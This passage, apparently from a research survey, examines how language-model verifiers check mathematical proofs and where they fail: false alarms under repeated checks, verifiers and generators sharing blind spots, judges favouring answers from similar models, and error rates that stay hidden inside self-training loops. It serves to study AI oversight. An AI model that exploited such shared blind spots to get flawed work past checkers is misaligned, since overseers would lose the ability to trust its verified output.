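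These grades are the paper's best evidence that the verifier misses few errors on problems of this kind. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, so the experts and the verifier agreed that the proof was right on 20 contest problems. On the unsolved problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. But 20 is a small sample. Even if one in ten accepted proofs were flawed, all 20 would be sound about 12% of the time. The grades also don't show how often the verifier marks down sound proofs, because the experts saw only the highest-scoring ones.

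The contest results also don't show what the meta-verifier contributed. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a second generator with a verifier whose reasons were never checked, and they report no such run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes another model, V3.2-Speciale, which was trained with the same proof data and reward method and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO and China Mathematical Olympiad. The method evidently transfers to a second model, but V3.2-Speciale also trained on other reasoning data, so its results don't isolate the effect of meta-verification.

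### What it takes to pass 64 checks

Requiring a proof to pass many checks lets fewer flawed proofs through but also rejects more sound ones. If each check accepts a proof with probability *a*, independently of the others, the proof passes all *k* checks with probability *a*ᵏ, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. The table applies this formula to Huang and Yang's five checks and DeepSeek's 64.

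| Chance that one check accepts the proof | Passes 5 checks | Passes 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | practically never |
| 90% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 94% |

For a sound proof, the first column is 100% minus the false alarm rate. If a verifier wrongly objects to sound proofs 10% of the time, more than half of them still pass five checks, but only about one in a thousand passes 64. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly half of sound proofs fail at least one of 64 checks. The more often a system repeats its checks, the more it depends on a verifier that rarely reports flaws that aren't there, so meta-verification has a practical use beyond making the critiques trustworthy.

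For a flawed proof, the first column is the chance that a single check misses the flaw. If that chance is 50%, the proof has almost no chance of passing all 64 checks, but if it is 99%, the proof passes all 64 more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that every sound proof is equally likely to trigger a false alarm. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a version for rates that differ between candidates, which can change the result greatly. Suppose the verifier never flags half of the sound proofs and wrongly flags the other half 20% of the time. The average false alarm rate is still 10%, but about 50% of sound proofs pass all 64 checks, because the first half always do. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict what such a rule will accept. The same is true of misses, since a few flaws that the verifier never detects will pass any number of checks.

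DeepSeek's search also gives proofs many chances to pass all 64 checks. If all 512 revised proofs in a round were sound, and each check had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one proof would pass every check about 45% of the time. Passing all 64 checks on a solved problem is therefore compatible with a fairly high rate of false alarms. The revisions probably lower that rate, since they spell out the steps that earlier checks objected to. But if all 512 proofs were flawed, and each check had an independent 90% chance of missing the error, the round would be just as likely to produce a flawed proof that passed every check.

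## How often reported flaws are false (2026)

DeepSeek reported an average score of 0.96 for its verifier's analyses, but the scores came from a meta-verifier that had also been used to reward the verifier during training. To find out how many reported flaws are real, researchers have to compare them with the flaws experts found in the same proofs, as several groups did in 2026. These groups first had to decide when two descriptions refer to the same flaw and whether a trivial but accurate complaint counts as false.

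### Matching objections to expert findings

For *AdvancedMathBench*, mathematicians with PhD-level training annotated 888 proofs that models wrote for university problems. They read past the first error, because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates it. They recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining both. One proof argued that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. It made a recoverable error in step 5, where it used the wrong sign convention, and a fatal one in step 9, where it treated the circle as the shortest curve without proving that a shortest curve exists.

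A verifier's objection matches an expert's if both are about the same step, for materially the same reason, and the proof's text supports the verifier's objection. Objections that don't match count as false, except those about anything after the first fatal error. The experts stopped recording errors there, so these objections count as false only if the text doesn't support them.

The model gpt-oss-120b does the matching with access to the experts' annotations, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. This task is easier than the one given to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which had to decide without such annotations whether a flaw was real. When gpt-oss-120b checked the proofs without the annotations, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones.

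The matching model gives each analysis one of four scores:

- 1 if the verdict is right and, for a flawed proof, the analysis finds all the relevant errors and raises no significant false objection;
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses some smaller ones or adds a few minor false objections;
- 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error, or buries the real problems under false ones;
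- 0 if the verdict is wrong.

The last column of this table shows the average credit for a correct rejection, calculated as the score for flawed proofs divided by the share rejected.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs, with reasons checked | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
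| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

These scores limit how many correct rejections could have rested on the poorest kind of analysis, though they don't measure the share of reported flaws that are false. GPT-5.5's correct rejections averaged 0.75, which is the average if half earned 1 and half earned 0.5, the score for the poorest analysis. At most half of them, then, had analysis that poor. For Claude Opus 4.8, the limit is about 15%.

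Claude rejected about half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but its reasons matched the experts' more closely. McAleese and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in models that critique code, where those that caught more bugs also reported more nonexistent ones. Claude may also have rejected mainly the proofs with the most obvious errors.

The researchers separately analyzed GPT-5.5's mistakes. It had rejected 95 sound proofs, and they attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. It had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant notation as serious errors. Most of these complaints therefore seem to have exaggerated real features of the proofs.

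In this benchmark, a proof counts as correct only if the experts recorded no errors, even recoverable ones. A verifier's complaint about notation therefore counts as a real flaw if an expert wrote it down and as a false alarm otherwise. The proofs were also unusually hard to judge, because the researchers selected ones on which a model's repeated checks disagreed. Verifiers may do better on ordinary proofs.

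### Training on the experts' reasons

The same four scores can serve as a reward. The researchers used them to train Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on about 2,000 expert annotations, and compared this with training that rewarded only the verdict. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper reports no such comparison. This table gives results on 94 proofs held out from training. Each row from the fourth onward adds one change to the row above it.

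| Version of the verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| More sound proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accept only if eight checks all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected by 4.8 percentage points, which is fewer than five proofs because the test had at most 94 flawed ones. The table counts only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the trained verifier reported fewer false flaws.

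Adding sound proofs to the training data had a much larger effect. The extra annotations came mostly from flawed proofs, and after training on them the verifier rejected more than 40% of sound proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that had passed a check by stronger models. The share of sound proofs the verifier accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%. These results suggest that a verifier trained on little sound work learns to object too often. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on flawed work, but McAleese and colleagues did not isolate the effect.

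Under GRPO, giving half credit for a wrong reason can also train a verifier to invent flaws. Suppose a verifier writes four analyses of a flawed proof. One cites the real flaw and earns 1, one rejects the proof mainly for invented flaws and earns 0.5, and two accept the proof and earn 0. The analysis that earns 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.30, so training makes analyses like it more common. Under DeepSeek's product reward, an analysis that cites only invented flaws earns 0 and gets a negative advantage in the same group. Half credit discourages inventing flaws only if enough of the other analyses find the real one.

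### Flaws introduced by rewriting

A verifier may invent a flaw because it loses track of a long argument. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to prevent this by having a model rewrite the proof as small components before checking it. Each component states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, all in ordinary language. The procedure has four steps:

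1. A model rewrites the proof, and an optional check compares the rewrite with the original and corrects differences.
2. A verifier checks each component separately, assuming that the components it relies on are correct.
3. A final check compares the reported errors with the original proof and decides which to keep.
4. The system repeats the process and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

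In one olympiad solution, an early component proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later component treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier detected the difference when the two statements were side by side.

Rewriting can also introduce flaws. If the rewriting model leaves out a sentence that rules out division by zero, for example, the verifier will correctly object to the rewritten component even though the original proof is sound. The final check is meant to catch such cases.

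Barkallah and colleagues tested the importance of the final check on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems in which experts had labelled every step. When the final model had to accept every reported error and only locate it in the original proof, the system did worse than a model that read the original directly. With the full final check, the system reported 28% fewer false errors per proof than direct reading after eight runs, while both methods found around 90% of the real errors. The full check could dismiss an objection for any reason and could also add errors, so the result doesn't show how many false objections came from the rewriting.

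The most direct comparison with experts used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and referee the answers that AI systems submit. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 of them flawed, with 24 distinct errors in all. An objection counted as a match only if it identified the same defect as a referee had. A single run of the system, using GPT-5.5 for every step, found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%, or about 16 real errors and five objections that matched none. The same model found 54% of the errors with a precision of 76% when it read the proofs directly. The rewriting therefore helped the model find about three more errors but barely changed the share of its findings that were false.

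The 77% figure is uncertain, partly because GPT-5.5 also did the matching. The researchers checked eight of its claimed matches and disagreed with two. The test included only three sound proofs, so it gives little evidence of how often the system objects to correct work. Precision would probably be lower in a collection where most proofs were sound, because of the base-rate effect.

### A final check that may not judge the mathematics

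For the First Proof test, the researchers restricted the final check. It could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original proof that already contained the reasoning reported as missing or misstated. Without such a passage, it had to keep the objection, even if the mathematics behind the objection was wrong.

The instructions justify this by the work the component verifier has already done. It can search the web for definitions, must compare each cited theorem's conditions with the way the proof uses it, and looks for counterexamples. The final check does none of this, so it might dismiss a sound objection because the proof reads convincingly. Finding a passage in the original is a narrower task, and a reader can check the quotation.

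The drawback is that a mistaken objection can survive. Suppose a proof applies a theorem to a function that is continuous but not differentiable, which the theorem allows. The component verifier mistakenly treats differentiability as a condition of the theorem and reports an error. The original proof doesn't show that the function is differentiable, because it isn't and doesn't need to be, so the final check has no passage to quote and must keep the false objection. Such cases are more likely because the verifier's instructions require it to report an error whenever it can't confirm a condition of a cited theorem.

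The verifier has many chances to make this mistake in a long proof because it checks every component in every run. As with DeepSeek's 64 checks, one mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound proof. Barkallah and colleagues didn't test the restricted check against one that could judge the mathematics, so nobody knows how many of the unmatched objections such a check would have removed, or how many real errors it would have dismissed.

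### What a valid objection must show

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a final check that evaluates the mathematics. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for mathematicians who receive far more machine-written solutions than they can read, few of which are correct. It therefore tries to reject as many flawed solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a set share of sound ones, such as 5%.

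One model proposes objections. It reads the whole solution, then halves and quarters of it, with the full text always available. Its instructions set four requirements for an objection:

- It must quote the disputed text, or say that the whole solution fails at the task, and must challenge what the solution actually claims.
- It must explain why the claim fails. If a justification is missing, it must identify what remains unproved.
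- It must show how the error undermines something the solution needs.
- The error must be one that a competent grader couldn't repair without a new idea.

A valid objection to the proof whose fourth line divides by a quantity that may be zero would quote that line, give a case in which the quantity is zero, show that the conclusion depends on the division, and explain why the zero case isn't routine. The invented complaint about line nine should fail the second requirement, because line nine applies its theorem correctly. But a model can also invent an explanation, so the requirements alone don't prevent false objections.

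A second model, the validator, therefore examines each objection separately, using the problem and full solution as context. It votes 16 times on whether the reported error is nonexistent, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one objection receives, and the system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

The table gives the share of flawed solutions rejected when the system may wrongly reject at most 5% of sound ones. All three methods use gpt-oss-120b. In the voting method, the model judges the whole solution 16 times.

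| Test | Voting on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing, which inflates the results in every column. Hard2Verify and First Proof also contain only 37 and 35 sound solutions in this version, so the 5% limit allows just one wrong rejection in each. In a fairer test, the researchers set the threshold on 100 other Putnam solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 sound ones, while the strictest voting rule rejected none.

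To reach that threshold, an objection needed all 16 votes. The two sound solutions that OSVerify rejected were official competition solutions, and in each case the validator had unanimously confirmed an error that should not have invalidated the proof. More votes from the same validator are unlikely to fix such mistakes. With an untrained validator, OSVerify could not reject any flawed Putnam solutions without also rejecting a sound one, but training the validator let it reject 85.8% of the flawed solutions without rejecting any sound ones.

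The validator's training data, however, include no examples of invented flaws in flawed solutions, which a reward for correct verdicts also fails to penalise. For sound solutions, the researchers labelled every proposed objection as unjustified. For flawed solutions, a model with access to a reference answer examined each objection five times. The researchers kept the objection as a justified example if at least three votes called it substantial, and discarded it otherwise.

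The test results have the same limitation because they count only verdicts. The table measures how well OSVerify filters solutions, which is what a mathematician with many solutions to check needs, but not how many of its objections are accurate.

Nie and colleagues also report that judging proposed errors is easier than judging whole solutions. They measured how well a model's scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On First Proof, the result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. However, the correct labels for the proposed errors came from another model, GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.90 measures agreement with that model, not with experts.

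The validator also improved the component checks from *Pseudo-Formalization*. With gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify, voting over those checks rejected 89.6% of flawed solutions under the 5% limit, and validating each objection raised this to 94.4%. When the system was not allowed to reject any sound solutions, validation raised the figure from zero to 92.6%. This suggests that a final check helps when it can judge the mathematics, but the experiment didn't use the First Proof version, where the final check isn't allowed to do that.

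### When the expert label is wrong

A reported flaw may be real even when an expert disagrees. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found errors in five of the 42 solutions that the original experts had labelled correct, and another expert confirmed the changes.

One of these solutions concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof depended on the claim that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. This is false for a square divided into one full-width rectangle on top and two smaller squares underneath, so the proof failed.

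Under the original labels, a verifier's report of this error would have counted as a false alarm. Because the test has so few sound solutions, five wrong labels make a large difference. A verifier that rejected those five and accepted the other 37 would have a measured false alarm rate of 12%, but a true rate of zero.

Mathematicians also confirmed errors that OSVerify found in recent research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, using stronger models than in the benchmark tests. It found at least one real mistake in each, although the main conclusions still held after correction. It also found a mistake in a draft about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. The paper doesn't report how many other objections the mathematicians dismissed, so the system's rate of false objections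 can't be calculated from these cases.

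## Errors that generator, verifier and meta-verifier share (2025 and 2026)

Twelve rounds of review by AI systems had missed the mistake in the Manin constant draft before OSVerify found it. Another check is useful only if it catches flaws that earlier checks missed, and a verifier's overall error rate doesn't show how often that happens. If two verifiers each miss 30% of flawed proofs, 9% of flawed proofs get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same proofs.

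The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

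similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, which are sometimes both right and occasionally pick the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

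Suppose two models agree on 75% of questions with ten options each. If each model is right half the time, they would agree on 28% by chance, and their similarity is 0.65. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 64% and their similarity falls to 0.30.

Goel and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended, and used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the others. Nine models then judged the open-ended answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the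 answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. To correct for accuracy, it counts only questions that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader.

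Both groups found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average accuracy than when both were average. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer mattered slightly more than accuracy (6.6 points against 5.0). Different companies may also offer the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

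Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors distort grading when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and another model gets 40 wrong, including 15 of the same ones. If the two give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15, the judge marks these nine correct. It also rejects the model's correct answers to the five questions that only the judge got wrong. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 60 + 9 − 5 = 64%, although its true accuracy is 60%. In the study, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models.

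### Why further checks stop helping

Repeated checks by the same verifier can also share errors, because a flaw it overlooks once is one it is likely to overlook again. If a flawed answer passes one check with probability *a*, it passes *k* independent checks, such as DeepSeek's 64, with probability *a*ᵏ. Because *a* differs between answers, the share of all flawed answers that pass *k* checks is the average of *a*ᵏ, which is larger than the *k*th power of the average of *a*.

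In each column of this table, 30% of flawed answers pass a single check.

| Checks | All flaws equally hard to catch | Difficulty varies smoothly | Some flaws invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

In the last column, 20% of flawed answers pass every check and the other 80% pass each check 12.5% of the time, so the share that passes one check is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30. After *k* checks the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ᵏ, which never falls below 20%. The second check removes most of the remaining catchable flaws, leaving almost none for later checks. Of every 30 flawed answers that pass the first check, 20 pass every check and an average of 1.25 of the other 10 pass the second, so the second check misses 71% of the flawed answers it receives.

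*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops this into a general model of a cascade, a series of checks that an answer must pass. The smoothly varying column uses an example from that paper, in which the share of flaws that survive falls as a power of the number of checks instead of exponentially. Han proves that each extra check provides less evidence than the one before unless every flaw is equally hard to catch.

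The paper also proves a limit on how much checking can help. If a share *s* of flawed answers passes every check, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, checking can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by at most 1/*s*. A generator that is right half the time starts with odds of 1 to 1, so if *s* is 20%, checking can raise them to at most 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Someone who assumed that each check missed flaws independently would expect 99.8% after five checks.

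False alarms can make additional checks harmful. In another of Han's examples, half the answers are correct, and a verifier accepts on average 67% of the correct answers and 30% of the flawed ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because some flawed answers pass nearly every time, while few correct ones do.

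These results are theorems about a simplified model, and the paper tests them only on simulated data. Han knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real generator and verifier. Tsui's average blind spot of 64.5% is a relative drop in accuracy, so it can't be used as *s*, although the paper cites it as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking.

Researchers could measure the correlation fairly easily by collecting a generator's wrong answers and having the verifier check each one twice. If the verifier accepts 30% of them on a single check but 21% both times, instead of the 9% expected if the checks were independent, its misses are strongly correlated. Estimating the ceiling is much harder, because a flaw that passes 97% of checks looks almost the same as one that always passes. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were barely enough to distinguish these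 cases, but 50 were enough.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures a related correlation on real data. The verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers gave about as much information about its errors as 1.7 independent answers would. The errors appear to come mostly from misreading formats such as fractions and square roots, so they provide little evidence about flaws in reasoning.

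### Which errors remain after training

Training on a verifier's rejections can change which errors remain. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a loop intended to save money by using a small model wherever possible:

1. The small model, called the student, answers a question.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects the answer without seeing the answer key.
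3. If the verifier accepts the answer, the user receives it. If not, a larger model called the teacher writes a replacement.
4. The student trains on the teacher's replacements.

The student receives corrections only for errors that the verifier detects, so the researchers conjecture that undetected errors persist while training removes the others. Suppose the student is wrong 40% of the time and the verifier misses 30% of those errors. Detected errors then make up 28% of all answers and undetected errors 12%. If training removes every detected error and leaves the others unchanged, the student is still wrong 12% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of those wrong answers. The verifier's miss rate has risen from 30% to 100% even though the verifier hasn't changed, and any answer it still rejects is correct.

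The final error rate could be lower than predicted if general improvement also fixes some undetected errors. Training the student on its accepted answers as well would raise the rate, because the student would practise the undetected errors.

Rajput and colleagues couldn't test the conjecture on language models, because the training made their students worse with every teacher they tried. In one loop, a 7-billion-parameter student answered school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini verified the answers. The true error rate of the answers delivered to users varied between 14% and 32% over the rounds, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is large. It shows that a verifier's error estimate can stay low while the answers get worse, but it doesn't show that undetected errors persist while others disappear.

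The researchers tested the conjecture in a simulation, using a simple classifier as the student and a verifier that accepted everything in one fixed region. Multiplying the initial error rate by the initial miss rate predicted a final error rate of 33% for delivered answers. The actual rate was 25%, or 30% when the student also trained on accepted answers, so the student's general improvement had fixed some undetected errors. With a perfect verifier, the rate fell to zero. The researchers acknowledge that some persistent error was almost built into the simulation, because the student never received corrections in that region.

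### When strong generators make subtle errors

Rajput and colleagues also measured miss rates without training. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and varied the size of the Qwen2.5 student on the school problems. The verifier missed 12% of the errors made by the student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by the student with 14 billion. The miss rates for the three largest students, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart.

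The researchers conclude that a verifier can miss a strong generator's errors because they are subtle, even when the verifier's own errors are unrelated to them. That is plausible, but they did not show that any verifier's errors were unrelated to the student's. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, so the correlation can change with the student even when the verifier stays the same. The larger students may have made mistakes that were subtler, more like GPT-4o-mini's own, or both.

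Strict grading may also account for some of the rise. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it didn't exactly match the key, and the 32-billion-parameter student failed 67 of 300 school problems, surprisingly many for a model of that size. If some of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format, any that the verifier accepted would be wrongly counted as misses.

On harder competition problems, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter student's errors, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini missed between 5% and 9%. All three verifiers come from OpenAI, so the improvement didn't require a verifier from a different developer. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

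*Hard2Verify* (2025), which introduced the proof benchmark from the previous section, also suggests that the subtlety of errors matters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at rejecting flawed answers written by Gemini, and errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to identify. Since GPT-5 had this difficulty too, a bias towards its own answers probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's result.

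*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for such a bias more directly, using questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own more readily than other models', even after the analysis accounted for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were. Subtle errors and errors shared with the verifier are therefore separate problems that can occur together.

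### A misread problem that passes every later check

Some errors leave no faulty step for a verifier to find. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Each change of state must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Model judges then check each change separately.

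This format makes hidden assumptions easier to notice. The researchers planted one error in each of 95 proofs and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. It caught 90 errors when it checked the changes separately and 79 when it judged each proof as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which it caught 29 of 32 with separate checks and 20 with whole-proof judging. It caught the same number of arithmetic errors both ways. A second check by the same model can therefore add information if the model examines the proof in a different form.

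But checking the changes can't reveal an error that never appears as an unjustified change. Saldivar and Slivinski give the example of an opening state that records "at most" as "at least". Suppose the problem asks how many subsets of a five-element set have at most two elements, which is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. A solution that starts from "at least two" will get 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26, and every step after the misreading will be valid. A meta-verifier that only reviews reported defects won't catch the error if the verifier accepted the misreading and reported none.

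*Theoria* has a separate judge that compares the opening state with the original problem. Saldivar and Slivinski say this judge can still miss subtle misreadings. They give the "at most" case as an illustration but don't report how often such errors occurred.

### Counting flaws that two checkers both miss

There is little direct evidence of how many flaws a verifier and its meta-verifier both miss. Measuring this would require proofs with known flaws, and Shao and colleagues did not publish such a measurement for DeepSeek's system.

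The closest measurements involve two checkers that work separately. In the planted-error test, GPT-5.5 caught 12 errors only by checking the changes separately and one only by judging the whole proof. It missed four errors both ways, while about one would be expected if the misses were unrelated.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Each contained five planted errors. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, so both missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

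These figures depend on an automatic matcher that compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors. Most of the Claude reviews were in English, so the matcher may have overlooked some errors that Claude found. Some errors may also be hard for any reviewer to find, so the two models may not share a specific weakness even if they miss many of the same errors.

Verifiers can also appear to share an error because the answer key is flawed. On 185 expert questions, Saldivar and Slivinski compared the answers accepted by *Theoria* and by two models that judged whole solutions. At least one of the three verifiers accepted an answer that the key counted as wrong on 15 questions, and all three did so on two. A panel of four model judges rated both questions ambiguous and never clearly favoured the official answer. The three verifiers may have been right, or the panel may have shared their mistake.

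### Checking with other models

One way to avoid shared errors is to use a verifier from another model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this by pairing generators and verifiers from 21 models trained to follow instructions or reason, using nine sets of problems. They measured each pairing's gain in the same way as the generation-verification gap. On average, models gained most from a verifier in another family and least from checking themselves. The gain was also smaller when the generator's and verifier's answers were more similar.

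Some of this pattern may come from the way Lu and colleagues averaged their results. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to remove, but when it checks other families, some of the answers come from weaker models and leave more room for improvement. Miss rates, the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts, avoid this problem. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

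In Song's experiment, a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. But on the 29 items where all the reviews were available, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. The mixed pair also included one of the best Claude runs, and single runs matched from 29 to 56 errors.

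A different model used as the reviewer can hallucinate flaws of its own. Song attributed 9.4% of the false reports from GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these reports claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

Goel and colleagues found that differences between models can also help in training. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed more from those of the labelling model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

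A vote among many models is less reliable when the models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak and strong models equal votes probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. Han cites another study in which nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

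### Tools, formal checkers and outside audits

A verifier can also avoid repeating the generator's mistake by obtaining new evidence. For example, running a program that divides 91 by 7 will show that a model is wrong to believe 91 is prime. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that this is why a model can usefully check its own work. The generator has the same tools, but the verifier can compare several attempts to find doubtful claims, then use the tools to check one of them. This helps only if something prompts the verifier to check the right claim, and comparing attempts won't do that if they all confidently call 91 prime.

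Formal checkers such as Lean catch invalid proof steps even when the models all miss them, but they don't catch misreadings of the problem. If a model translates "at most two" as "at least two", Lean will accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement, and a second model that shares the misreading may approve the translation.

Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small sample of answers against a trusted source outside the loop. A random sample that includes accepted answers can reveal the true error rate, which may not be apparent from the verifier's own figures. Random checks are less efficient for correcting the errors. In their simulation, checking 40% of items at random and training on the corrections lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks went to items the verifier already judged well. Using four verifiers with unrelated blind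 regions lowered the rate to 14%, but required four checks per answer. The simulation made those regions unrelated by design, which developers can't do with real models.

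## What happens when unsound tasks enter self-play (2026)

An outside audit compares a loop's answers with the truth, which assumes that every task has a true answer. When a model writes the tasks, some have no true answer because the proposed program crashes or prints something different each time it runs. The self-play systems of 2025 filtered their tasks, and R-Zero's scores fell by only a few points without its filter. But when Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, removed the filter, or data gate, from a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, accuracy fell almost to zero. They conclude that the data gate matters more for stability than the rewards do.

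### A self-play loop with a removable gate

Qwen3-4B-Base acts as both proposer and solver, under different prompts. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the printed output. With the gate on, a task enters the training pool only if the program runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable proposal enters. The pool holds up to 16,384 tasks, and the solver trains on a mixture of new tasks and older ones from the pool, so it can train on the same bad task many times.

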